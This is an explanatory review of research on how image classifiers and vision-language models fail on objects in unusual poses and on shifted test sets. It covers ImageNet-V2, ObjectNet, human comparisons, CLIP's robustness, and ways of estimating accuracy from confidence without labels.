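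Networks that learn to recognize some objects at every in-plane rotation don't always recognize another object at a rotation missing from its training images. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) trained three kinds of network on handwritten digits rotated in steps of 45°. The training data included nine digits at all eight angles and the tenth, such as the 5, at every angle except upright. The networks did well on new images of the combinations they had seen but much worse on the missing upright digit, and training them for over 1,000 passes through the data didn't help.

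Their explanation uses a theory in which a very wide network labels a new image x by comparing it with every training image xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where k measures how similar the network's design makes two images, and training sets the weights αᵢ. The closest 5s to an upright 5 are tilted by 45°, while upright 3s and 6s may resemble it more. The fact that the other nine digits keep their labels when rotated doesn't enter the comparison. Perin and Deny conclude that such a network succeeds when two conditions hold together: the classes look different enough, and the training angles are close enough to each other. Their networks did improve with smaller steps. This may be why Cooper and colleagues had more success with in-plane rotations, since their aircraft appeared in continuous ranges of orientation.

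### A search through the poses of thirty objects

Alcorn and colleagues used computer graphics to test poses that photographers rarely capture. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects belonging to ImageNet classes, including 20 vehicles, against a plain grey background. In common views, the Inception-v3 network labelled 83% of the renders correctly, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photos, so computer graphics alone didn't lower its accuracy. They then randomized each object's orientation, position in the frame and distance from the camera, and rendered it under three kinds of lighting. The network's median accuracy across the objects was only 3.09%.

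This figure reflects more than orientation, because some renders show an object so far away that it covers few pixels, and a person might struggle with those too. To separate the factors, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network classified correctly and changed one setting at a time to a random value. Changing one of the three rotation angles made the network fail 69 to 83% of the time, and changing the distance made it fail 81% of the time. Moving the object sideways made it fail 42% of the time and moving it vertically 49%, so the network's tolerance of shifts is also limited. Rotation still matters a great deal, since the network was far more accurate across the same range of settings on ball-like objects, which look similar from every side.

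The failures also seemed to transfer between networks. Two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, misclassified 99.9% and 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. The AlexNet result is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because AlexNet mislabelled 99.7% of random poses of these objects anyway. Stronger evidence comes from YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different photo collection, which failed on 75.5% of the poses tested.

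Alcorn and colleagues then added images of misclassified poses to AlexNet's training data. Its error rate on random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. With one 3D model per class, the network could learn to recognise a particular bus from every side without learning much about buses in general. Training on thousands of different buses might therefore still work.

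### Thirty-eight networks

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rotated 17 objects in steps of 2° about one axis at a time. They kept each object centred and at a fixed distance so that changes in distance could not affect the results. They skipped rotations that only produced ordinary views, such as spinning a truck on the road. They chose objects that a standard network recognised more than 90% of the time when the objects were within 10° of upright.

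All 38 networks were less accurate on unusual poses than on nearly upright ones, by 29.5 percentage points on average and by 14.5 to 45.5 points individually. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 ("Noisy Student" below), which had trained on 300 million images, including rotated and sheared copies, had the smallest drop. It still mistook a cannon at 90° for a harp and a tank for a shield.

Some mistakes occur because the view hides features needed to identify the object. Noisy Student confused a hammerhead shark with other sharks when the hammerhead's head was out of sight, and people would do the same. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) separates such "accidental" viewpoints, where an unlucky alignment hides an object's shape, from those that are merely unfamiliar to a model. Across the several large vision models it studied, the accidental views were mostly the same, but the unfamiliar ones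 differed. One would expect this if accidental views depend mainly on the object's geometry and unfamiliar ones on each model's training. Captions generated from the models' internal features were accurate for stable views but often wrong for accidental and unfamiliar ones.

For most of the 38 networks, objects rotated in depth were only slightly harder to classify than objects rotated in the image plane. All the networks did worst when the object was rotated 90° in depth. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a rotated object, while the best networks did better when the whole picture was rotated. Abbas and Deny suggest that the upright background helped the weaker networks, but that its mismatch with the object made classification harder for the better ones.

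Unusual conditions also combine. When Abbas and Deny turned objects about all three axes and made them smaller as well, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points from its level on usual poses. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

P(correct when turned and small) ≈ P(correct when turned) × P(correct when small).

If pose and size affect recognition independently, a network that recognises 80% of turned objects and 70% of small ones should recognise about 56% of objects that are both. Each further change would lower the score again, so a network that performs fairly well on each change alone could still fail on most images that combine several.

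Accuracy dropped less on real photos. Abbas and Deny tested the networks on images from CO3D, a dataset of videos that workers filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on photos of the same classes in Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on both. Someone who walks around a chair films its back but doesn't turn it upside down. A robot that tidies a warehouse after an earthquake would encounter more of the difficult poses than a phone app that identifies furniture, so we shouldn't expect a drop of 29.5 or 5.2 points in every application.

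### People and networks on the same images

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with 24 people on 147 images of 51 objects. Each object appeared in an upright pose and in an unusual pose that the network Noisy Student classified correctly, and 45 of the objects also appeared in an unusual pose that it misclassified. For each image, people and networks chose between the correct label and one wrong label taken from Noisy Student's predictions.

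Each person first saw images for 40 or 150 milliseconds, each followed by a flickering pattern meant to interrupt further processing. Later they saw the same images with no time limit and took 2 seconds on average to answer.

| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
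| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The last four rows are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. Their results varied far more on the unusual poses than on the upright ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash made about two mistakes on the unusual poses, about as many as people who had unlimited time.

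Guessing between two labels gives 50%, so the networks' 67.1% accuracy overstates the share of images they recognise. If a network recognises a share r of the images and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2. An accuracy of 67.1% therefore means it recognises 34%. The same correction gives 40% for people at 40 milliseconds and 95% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The correction is approximate because the wrong labels were ones that a network had rated as plausible, and a network that tends to choose them will do worse than chance on the images it doesn't recognise.

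### Was the comparison fair?

Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the unusual poses because one network, Noisy Student, had failed on them. They left it out of the comparison, but networks tend to share mistakes, so the selection may still exaggerate the gap between networks and people. The other five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that Noisy Student got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong, while people did equally well on both. A gap remains on the poses Noisy Student got right, where people were nearly perfect and the best of the five networks scored 82%.

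The selection exaggerates the gap. Ollikka and colleagues put Noisy Student's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, but its failures make up 47% of their unusual poses. Reweighting the poses it classifies correctly to 85.5% and its failures to 14.5% gives the networks an average accuracy of 0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2%, or about 76%. This is a rough estimate, since the failure rate comes from a different set of objects, but the networks still trail people by more than 20 points.

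Another objection is that the images are computer renders without backgrounds, which the networks had not trained on. Ollikka and colleagues checked this by turning the objects only 10° either way from upright, and the five networks scored between 91.1% and 100%. Unfamiliar graphics can't explain a fall to 67.1% when the networks do so well on the same graphics near upright. The researchers deliberately left out the background to force both people and networks to rely on the object. The scores therefore don't show how well either would do in a real scene, where the background might help or mislead.

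Choosing between two labels is also easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, and seeing the options may help people and networks differently. A person who can't make out an object can check whether "stretcher" fits the picture better than "matchstick", whereas an ordinary classifier scores all of its classes without being given the two options. Vision-language models are given the options, which may partly explain why most of them beat the classifiers, though the Claude models were given them too and didn't. Swapping the order of the options made no difference to the vision-language models. Rewording the question changed GPT-4o's score on the harder poses from 76% to 78% and Gemini's from 95% to 91%, too little to explain the differences between models.

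Gemini's result is harder to interpret. The 3D objects came from a public website, and Ollikka and colleagues caution that Gemini may have been trained on them. Its training data may also have included more images, or more rotated objects, than the other models' data. Google has published too little about the training data to confirm or rule out these possibilities.

### Why people need more time

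When people saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, they and the five classifiers had almost the same accuracy on unusual poses. This suggests, but does not show, that a glance works like a single pass through a network and that people use extra time for something networks lack.

Ollikka and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how far two observers get the same images right and wrong beyond chance. Networks agreed with one another significantly more than they agreed with people. All five networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised its overall structure even when they saw the image for only 40 milliseconds. At that speed, people confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the networks got it right, perhaps from the pattern on the jellyfish's body. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people rely more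 on structure and networks more on detail, but acknowledge that testing this properly would require changing an object's texture and structure separately.

They suggest that the brain may need the extra time to gather noisy evidence, that signals may pass back and forth between its visual areas, or that the eyes may move to inspect one part after another. Eye movements can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy had already risen from 69.8% to 88.4% by 150 milliseconds, too soon for them to contribute much. Older experiments also found that people take longer to name an object the further it is from upright. The five classifiers, by contrast, do the same amount of computation for every image, however hard it is.

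### Training on turned images

Developers can easily rotate training pictures, but this only turns objects within the image plane. Noisy Student, which was trained on such pictures, classified objects very accurately when Abbas and Deny rotated the whole image, but less accurately when they rotated the object out of that plane.

Training on rotated copies can also lower accuracy on ordinary photos. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) trained a standard network from scratch on nine image collections. Adding copies turned by 90°, 180° and 270° reduced its average accuracy on ordinary test images by 7.7 points. Most of those images are the right way up, so the network had to learn views that rarely appear in the test. The result doesn't show how much the rotations would improve accuracy on unusual poses.

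Training images that show objects rotated in depth must come from either photos taken from many sides or 3D models. In 2022, Abbas and Deny doubted that anyone had enough high-quality 3D models to match the scale at which the best networks are trained.

Larger datasets of ordinary photos seem to help, perhaps because they contain more rare views. In Abbas and Deny's comparison, the networks trained on 300 million or more images generally did best. The exceptions were CLIP models, which had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes. But SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, did no better than Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images and rotated copies, and SWAG scored only 70.1% on Ollikka and colleagues' images of objects in unusual poses. The networks also differ in size and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data.

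### Building rotation into the network

Another remedy is to build a network that doesn't have to learn about rotation from examples. A network f is invariant to a rotation R if f(Rx) = f(x), meaning that its output stays the same when the picture x is rotated. It is equivariant if rotating the picture changes the output in a known way. In Hölzl and colleagues' network, a quarter-turn of the picture moves the same features into a different set of slots, so the network represents the orientation without having to relearn each object.

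Trained from scratch, this network was on average 10.3 points more accurate than the standard one, with about a sixth as many adjustable weights. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, roughly following

gain in points = 52.7 − 9.7 × log₁₀(number of training images).

That adds about 14 points with 10,000 images, but the gain disappears by about 267,000. When both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, the standard one scored 2.8 points higher.

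The gain of 10.3 points was again measured on ordinary test images, so it doesn't show that the design solves the problem of unusual poses. Gains reached 27.9 points on photos of aircraft, which have a clear right way up, but were less than 2 points on tissue slides, where orientation varies more. Hölzl and colleagues conclude that the design mainly makes up for a shortage of training data. Its guarantee also covers only quarter-turns within the image plane, so it gives the network no information about what the underside of a bus looks like.

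Training on several views of the same scene is more promising for turns in depth. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested whether models could pick out the object that doesn't match the others when the views differ. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, a model trained on multiple views scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%. DINOv2, which learned from single images and serves as the multi-view model's first stage, scored 28.5%. The task requires matching shapes without naming them, so a model that does it well might still misclassify an upturned bus. But the results show that a model can learn how an object's appearance changes with viewpoint if its training rewards this.

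### Recognition, rotation and viewpoint in 2026

Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on the tests by Abbas and Deny or by Ollikka and colleagues. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already close to perfect on the 147 images in 2024, so that set may be too easy to reveal differences between the best current models. Most newer studies of rotation are about a different question.

The closest study is *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could tell if rotating one picture would produce another. With photos turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of the true matches and never accepted a false one. It identified 85% of the matches among sketches and 70% among handwritten characters from 50 scripts. The strongest models may therefore handle in-plane rotations of ordinary photos well, though matching two photos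 is easier than naming an object from one. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rejected almost every pair, whether or not the pictures matched. Its accuracy on photos was 50.25%, about what answering "no" every time would have scored.

Qiu and colleagues think that models rely on recognising what a picture shows instead of comparing shapes. They also think models do better on familiar scripts. The drop in performance from photos to sketches supports this explanation. GPT-5.2's results on letters fit it less well, since the model found only 53% of the matches among printed English letters, which it must have seen far more often than most of the handwritten scripts.

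Recognizing an object and judging how far it has turned are separate skills. A classifier needs to give a bus the same label at every angle, so it can succeed while discarding the angle. In *RotBench* (2025), leading models could nearly always tell when a picture was upright and usually when it was upside down, but had more trouble with quarter-turns. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested 3D rotation using photos of 73 products on a turntable. Twelve models averaged 88% accuracy at detecting whether an object had turned, but only 40.5% at judging whether the turn was small, medium or large. Guessing would score 33.3% on the second task, and people scored 88.9%. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 53.1%.

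When asked for the exact angle of rotation, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined most closely answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 92% of the time, and they did much the same without the pictures. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal features estimated the rough size of the rotation more accurately than the model's own answers did, so the features contained some of the information missing from the answers. When Wang and colleagues fed such estimates back to three models as text, average scores across the eight tasks in their benchmark rose by 8 to 13 points.

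Predicting the result of a turn is harder still, at least for the nine fairly small open models tested in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study used strings that still make sense upside down, such as 68, which becomes 89. Seven of the models could read at least 89% of the strings both before and after the turn. When shown only the original, no model correctly predicted the turned version more than about 6% of the time. The models also struggled when given the string as text with no image, so this failure is weak evidence about how well they see.

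Recognising a place from a new viewpoint requires a sense of how several objects are arranged. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts a test doctors use to examine spatial memory. A model sees a computer-generated landscape with four peaks and has to pick it out from four candidates after the colours and textures change. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 100% when the viewpoint stayed the same but only 31% when it moved, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65% and 39%. A human observer scored 100% and 82%, though this seems to be a single person.

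The models retained some information about the layout. In the hard version of the test, the peaks in the most similar wrong candidate were typically about 7 metres from their positions in the right one. When Frey chose wrong candidates that differed by about 31 metres, scores on the moved viewpoints rose from 39% to 85% for Gemini and from 31% to 55% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The open models, including one with 72 billion weights, showed no clear improvement.

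## Can ordinary accuracy or confidence predict failure on new images?

A developer about to use a classifier at a new hospital or wildlife camera usually knows its accuracy on the original test set and its confidence on the new images, meaning the probability it gives to the label it chooses. Neither figure requires anyone to label new images, but neither reliably warns of failure. Accuracy on the original test set is often a good guide to which of several classifiers will do best on new images, but a poor guide to how well the best one will do. Confidence is unreliable because a classifier calculates it from the same features that produce its mistakes.

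### Rebuilding two test sets

The mildest way to change a test set is to rebuild it by the same method. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes. The new ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images.

| Classifier | Original test set | Rebuilt test set |
|---|---|---|
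| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, older method without a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The ranking hardly changed. PNASNet went from first to third among the ImageNet classifiers, and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line described the relationship well:

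ImageNet-V2 accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2 points.

For CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.69 extra points on the new ones. Slopes above 1 mean that the best classifiers lost the least accuracy, which is the evidence against tuning mentioned earlier. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have lowered every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount. With 10,000 images, chance is unlikely to have caused the drop.

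That leaves some difference between the old and new images. ImageNet's creators had shown candidate photos to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to pick the photos that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of photos and checked the labels in each by hand.

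| How they chose the photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varied by 14 points between sets of correctly labelled photos from one website. The best and worst of nearly all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks tested differed by about the same amount. A classifier's "ImageNet accuracy" therefore depends heavily on how obvious an example of its class a photo had to be to get into the test.

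### Why the copied test was harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the version with the 11.8-point drop was harder than the original because Recht and colleagues had estimated each photo's selection frequency from only about ten workers. The two were supposed to be equally easy.

Suppose 90% of workers would pick a clear photo and 60% would pick a doubtful one. If ten workers vote, a clear photo has a 93% chance of getting at least eight votes, and a doubtful one has a 17% chance. In a raw pool of 100 clear photos and 900 doubtful ones, about 93 clear photos and 151 doubtful ones will get at least eight votes. In an already filtered collection of 900 clear photos and 100 doubtful ones, the numbers are about 837 and 17. The photos with at least eight votes are therefore mostly doubtful in the raw pool but nearly all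 clear in the filtered collection. ImageNet resembles the filtered collection, and the new photos came from a raw pool.

Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the earlier votes. They also repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

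They then estimated what accuracy would have been if the two sets had matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker votes reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are a noisy measure, and a statistical model that allowed for the remaining noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

So about 8 of the 11.7 points come from a flaw in the copying. This weakens the claim that classifiers fail on new photos that are just like the old ones, but it doesn't make the classifiers any more reliable. People accepted the new photos only 4.5 points less often than the old ones, and that small difference lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 8 points.

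### Household objects in random poses

ImageNet-V2 still consists of photos that people chose to share on Flickr. To avoid photographers' usual habits, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of 50 orientations for the object, and a camera position above it, beside it or at 45 degrees, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The workers sent in 95,824 photos, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. Many workers who didn't own an object had photographed a picture of it on a screen, and those photos were very easy for classifiers.

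ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared classes, six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet photos. Classifiers that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores didn't close. Seven people asked to name the objects in the photos were right about 95% of the time.

Barbu and colleagues tested whether the failures came from a superficial quirk of the new photos, such as phone camera quality, that a network could learn to handle from a few examples. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet photos. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight photos per class, and to only 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight photos per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average.

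It is less clear how much each of the three random choices contributes. For each class, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms, camera positions and orientations by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the results at each rank over all classes. The gap between best and worst was 15 points for rooms, 15 for camera positions and 20 for orientations. But ranking the rooms separately for each class produces a gap even if the room makes no difference. A class has about 164 photos, or 41 per room. If true accuracy were 30% in every room, chance alone would put the best room about 15 points above the worst, and the best of the three camera positions about 10 points above the worst. These gaps would be somewhat smaller in practice because some classes are much easier than others. Still, this breakdown is weak evidence that the room matters. The experiments in the previous two sections are better evidence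 that background and pose affect accuracy.

Another difference, according to Borji (2020) in *ObjectNet Dataset*, is that ImageNet photos often show a single object close up, while many ObjectNet photos show a cluttered room with one correct label. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photos of the shared classes and ran six classifiers on the boxes alone. The classifiers scored 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole photos. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

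The correction to the published result is smaller because Borji's scores on whole photos were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, perhaps because the two programs prepared the images differently. The cropped scores were only about 10 to 15 points above the published ones. Borji estimates that even adding 30 points to the published scores would leave a gap of at least 15 points. Cropping removes other objects and most of the background and also makes the object larger, so we can't tell which of these changes produced the gain. Borji also found some wrong labels and some objects that people could hardly recognise, so part of the remaining gap comes from the labels and photos rather than the classifiers.

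### A line between old and new accuracy

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why rankings survive a change of test set. Suppose each classifier has a skill *s* and each image has a difficulty. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Let σ be 1, and let the new test set have a mean difficulty of 0.5 instead of 0. A classifier with a skill of 1 falls from 76% to 64%, and one with a skill of 2 falls from 92% to 86%. The more skilled classifier stays ahead and loses less.

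The inverse of Φ, called the probit (Φ⁻¹), turns an accuracy back into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. On that scale, accuracy on each test set is a linear function of skill, so the accuracies on the two sets are also linearly related.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines using more than 3,000 trained models. R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that a line explains, was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for worst-region accuracy on satellite photos from later years. Deep networks and much older methods followed the same lines. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the images moved it along the line but not off it.

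The fit was weaker for wildlife cameras at new locations, with an R² of 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained only on camera-trap photos.

A developer can use such a line to choose between classifiers, but can't predict how accurate the chosen one will be without knowing where the line lies, which differs from one change to the next. By the formula above, a classifier with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should score about 69% on ImageNet-V2, but a classifier of the same generation would lose 40 points or more on ObjectNet. Finding the line for a new hospital normally takes labelled images from that hospital, and a developer who has those can measure accuracy directly.

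### When the more accurate classifier does worse

The model of skill and difficulty assumes that every classifier is good at the same thing, but a grass detector is good at something else. Relying more on grass can raise a classifier's accuracy on images of cows and camels in their usual places, but it lowers accuracy on images taken at a zoo.

Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new images for Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. The new images came from another hospital, which stained and scanned its tissue differently. Networks that scored 95% on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. Averaging each network over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Randomly altering the training images, for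 example by changing their colours, reduced it a good deal.

Some artificial changes also weakened the linear relationship between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on changed ones. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 photos independently at each pixel, R² was 0.44. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation and correlation between pixels as the photos, R² rose to 0.93. A mathematical version of their theory predicts this. If a change alters all directions of variation in proportion, classifiers keep their relative ranking. If it adds variation mostly where the training images had little, classifiers that are sensitive in those directions lose more accuracy than others, and ordinary accuracy doesn't show which ones.

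Models that do better on familiar images can even do worse on new ones. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), where "ID" means images from the familiar source and "OOD" means images from a different one, found cases of this on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. An earlier large comparison had seen no such trade-off. The disagreement may come partly from how far the new images differ from the old, since the pattern varied with the size of the shift.

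Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one cause of this reversal. Training labels often contain errors, and a flexible model can fit a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the class. Relying on those details does little harm on the ordinary test if they hardly vary among the familiar images, but it changes the model's answers at a new site where they vary widely. They prove that the error on new images can be large under these conditions in a simple linear model, and they show the reversal on real datasets. Larger training sets didn't fix it and sometimes made it worse.

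Picking the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy is usually safe when the new images are a somewhat harder version of the old ones. But when a shortcut may have helped on the old images, the most accurate classifier can be the one that relies on it most. Choosing among the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues by their pooled scores would have favored the network that relied most on a shortcut.

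### Why CLIP lies above the line

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on new images exceeds what the line predicts. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, became known for its high effective robustness. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* that a widely used version of CLIP scores 66.7% on ImageNet and 60.9% on ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues' line predicts 53.9% on ImageNet-V2, so this version has an effective robustness of 7 points.

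Researchers disagree about whether CLIP's strong performance on new images comes from its training method or its training data. Learning from captions instead of fixed labels might give CLIP more general features. But its training pictures came from all over the web, so the new test images may resemble pictures it has already seen.

An experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests that captions aren't essential. They applied networks trained on ImageNet directly to CIFAR-10 photos, allowing only answers that matched CIFAR-10's classes. These networks had learned from ordinary labels, yet they lay further above the line than CLIP did. Like CLIP, they had not trained on CIFAR-10's training images.

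A third possible explanation is that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has an advantage on the CIFAR-10 test set because it has learned that collection's quirks, and it loses this advantage on any other set. A model that never learned those quirks has no such advantage to lose, so a small drop may reflect a lower starting point as much as a better result on new images. ResNet-152 falls by 11.3 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 and CLIP by only 5.9, but ResNet-152 still scores higher on ImageNet-V2, at 67.0%. Miller and colleagues also cite work in which models' accuracy rose but their effective robustness fell as researchers trained them further on the task's own images, as one would expect if the models were acquiring this kind of advantage.

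Home advantage can't be the full explanation, since pretraining on the right data also seems to help. Pretraining on ImageNet put models on a different line for wildlife-camera photos but not for satellite photos. Miller and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet shows animals and scenes from many angles, which helps at a new camera location, while satellite photos are always taken from directly overhead. Udandarao and colleagues found that CLIP got worse without the training images most similar to the test images, which also supports the data explanation. Separating the two explanations properly requires varying the training data while keeping the kind of model fixed, and vice versa.

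CLIP's robustness is uneven, whatever its source. Huang and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 46.1% on sketches of the ImageNet classes and to 25.5% on photos with artificial damage such as noise. Accuracy rose to 74.0% on ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renditions, but that score isn't comparable with the others because the test has 200 classes instead of 1,000.

Huang and colleagues also tested more than 20 ways of adjusting CLIP to new images as they arrive, without labels. The method that did best on four natural changes raised average accuracy on them from 57.2% to 63.0%. It also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos from 66.7% to 70.3%, so the gap between ordinary and changed images narrowed by only about two points. A different method did best on damaged photos, with 30.9% accuracy, and two methods scored below 5%. A developer would need to know what kind of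 change to expect before choosing a method.

### Why confidence can stay high

Softmax, the step that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "fox", "badger" and "empty" give "fox" a probability of 67%, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10. Suppose somebody photographs a wolf, which isn't one of the three classes. It matches "fox" poorly, with a score of −8, and "badger" and "empty" even worse, with scores of −13 and −14. The classifier answers "fox" with 99% confidence. The probabilities have to add up to 100% over the three classes, so none can go to "none of these".

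Confidence can also mislead when the correct class is on the list. The grass detector's 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated on the original photos. If every new photo shows a camel on grass, the detector will be wrong every time, but its confidence will stay at 95% because the features it uses haven't changed.

Confidence can also depend on an arbitrary scale, so the same raw scores can produce very low or very high confidence. In CLIP, the raw score for a label is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the image and the text, which always lies between −1 and 1. With 1,000 classes, applying softmax directly to these scores could never give a label a probability above about 0.7%. If CLIP first divides the scores by 0.01, a lead of just 0.05 makes a label about 148 times as probable as its rival.

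Confidence can help predict failure if wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, try to widen this gap for CLIP by comparing new photos with labelled ones. They take at least ten labelled photos of each class and fit a bell-shaped distribution to CLIP's internal features for them. When CLIP labels a new photo "husky", their method checks how typical the photo's features are of huskies and averages the result with CLIP's own confidence. This can lower the score for a dog of another breed that matches the word "husky" well but looks unlike the husky photos.

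On five datasets, this method separated right answers from wrong ones better than ten alternatives, with an AUROC 4 to 23% higher than the next best method. It requires labelled photos that resemble the new ones, which a developer may not have when the hospital or camera changes. Lin and colleagues report that it still works when the labelled and new photos differ moderately.

Confidence is more informative about groups of images than about single ones. Huang and colleagues found that CLIP's average confidence on a batch of images correlated strongly with its accuracy on that batch. If confidence drops sharply at a new site, something has probably changed. Steady confidence is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a model can be confident and wrong, as with the camels on grass.

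### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images from signals such as confidence. One of the simplest, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled images from the familiar source. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of these images right. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of all these images exceed, say 0.7. If only 75% of the new images exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy on them is 75%. This method allows for an overconfident classifier, as long as it is overconfident in the same way on the new images.

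Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a second opinion. Their method, FRAP, compares the classifier with a general model such as CLIP, in five steps:

1. Both models calculate probabilities for every new image.
2. FRAP divides CLIP's scores by a constant before softmax, choosing the constant that brings CLIP's probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's over all the new images. This puts the two on a similar scale.
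3. For each image, it averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the model that is more confident. The result stands in for the missing label.
4. It scores the image by multiplying the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged probability for that class, and adding up the products.
5. Using labelled images from the familiar source, it finds the threshold at which the share of low scores equals the classifier's known error rate. The share of new images below that threshold is the estimated error rate.

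Suppose the fox classifier gives a photo a 90% probability of "fox", and CLIP, after rescaling, gives "fox" 20%. The classifier's weight is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 0.53, and the weighted average for "fox" is 0.57. The score is 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 0.43, or 0.56. If CLIP had given "fox" 80% instead, the score would have been 0.78. With a threshold of 0.7, FRAP would count the classifier's prediction as an error in the first case and as correct in the second.

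Li and colleagues tested FRAP on 18 combinations of training data and type of change. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true error rates.

| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 points |
| COTT, which compares the predicted labels with the familiar class frequencies | 6.7 points |
| FRAP with random probabilities in place of CLIP's | 8.1 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.5 points |
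| CLIP's labels treated as correct | 10.3 points |
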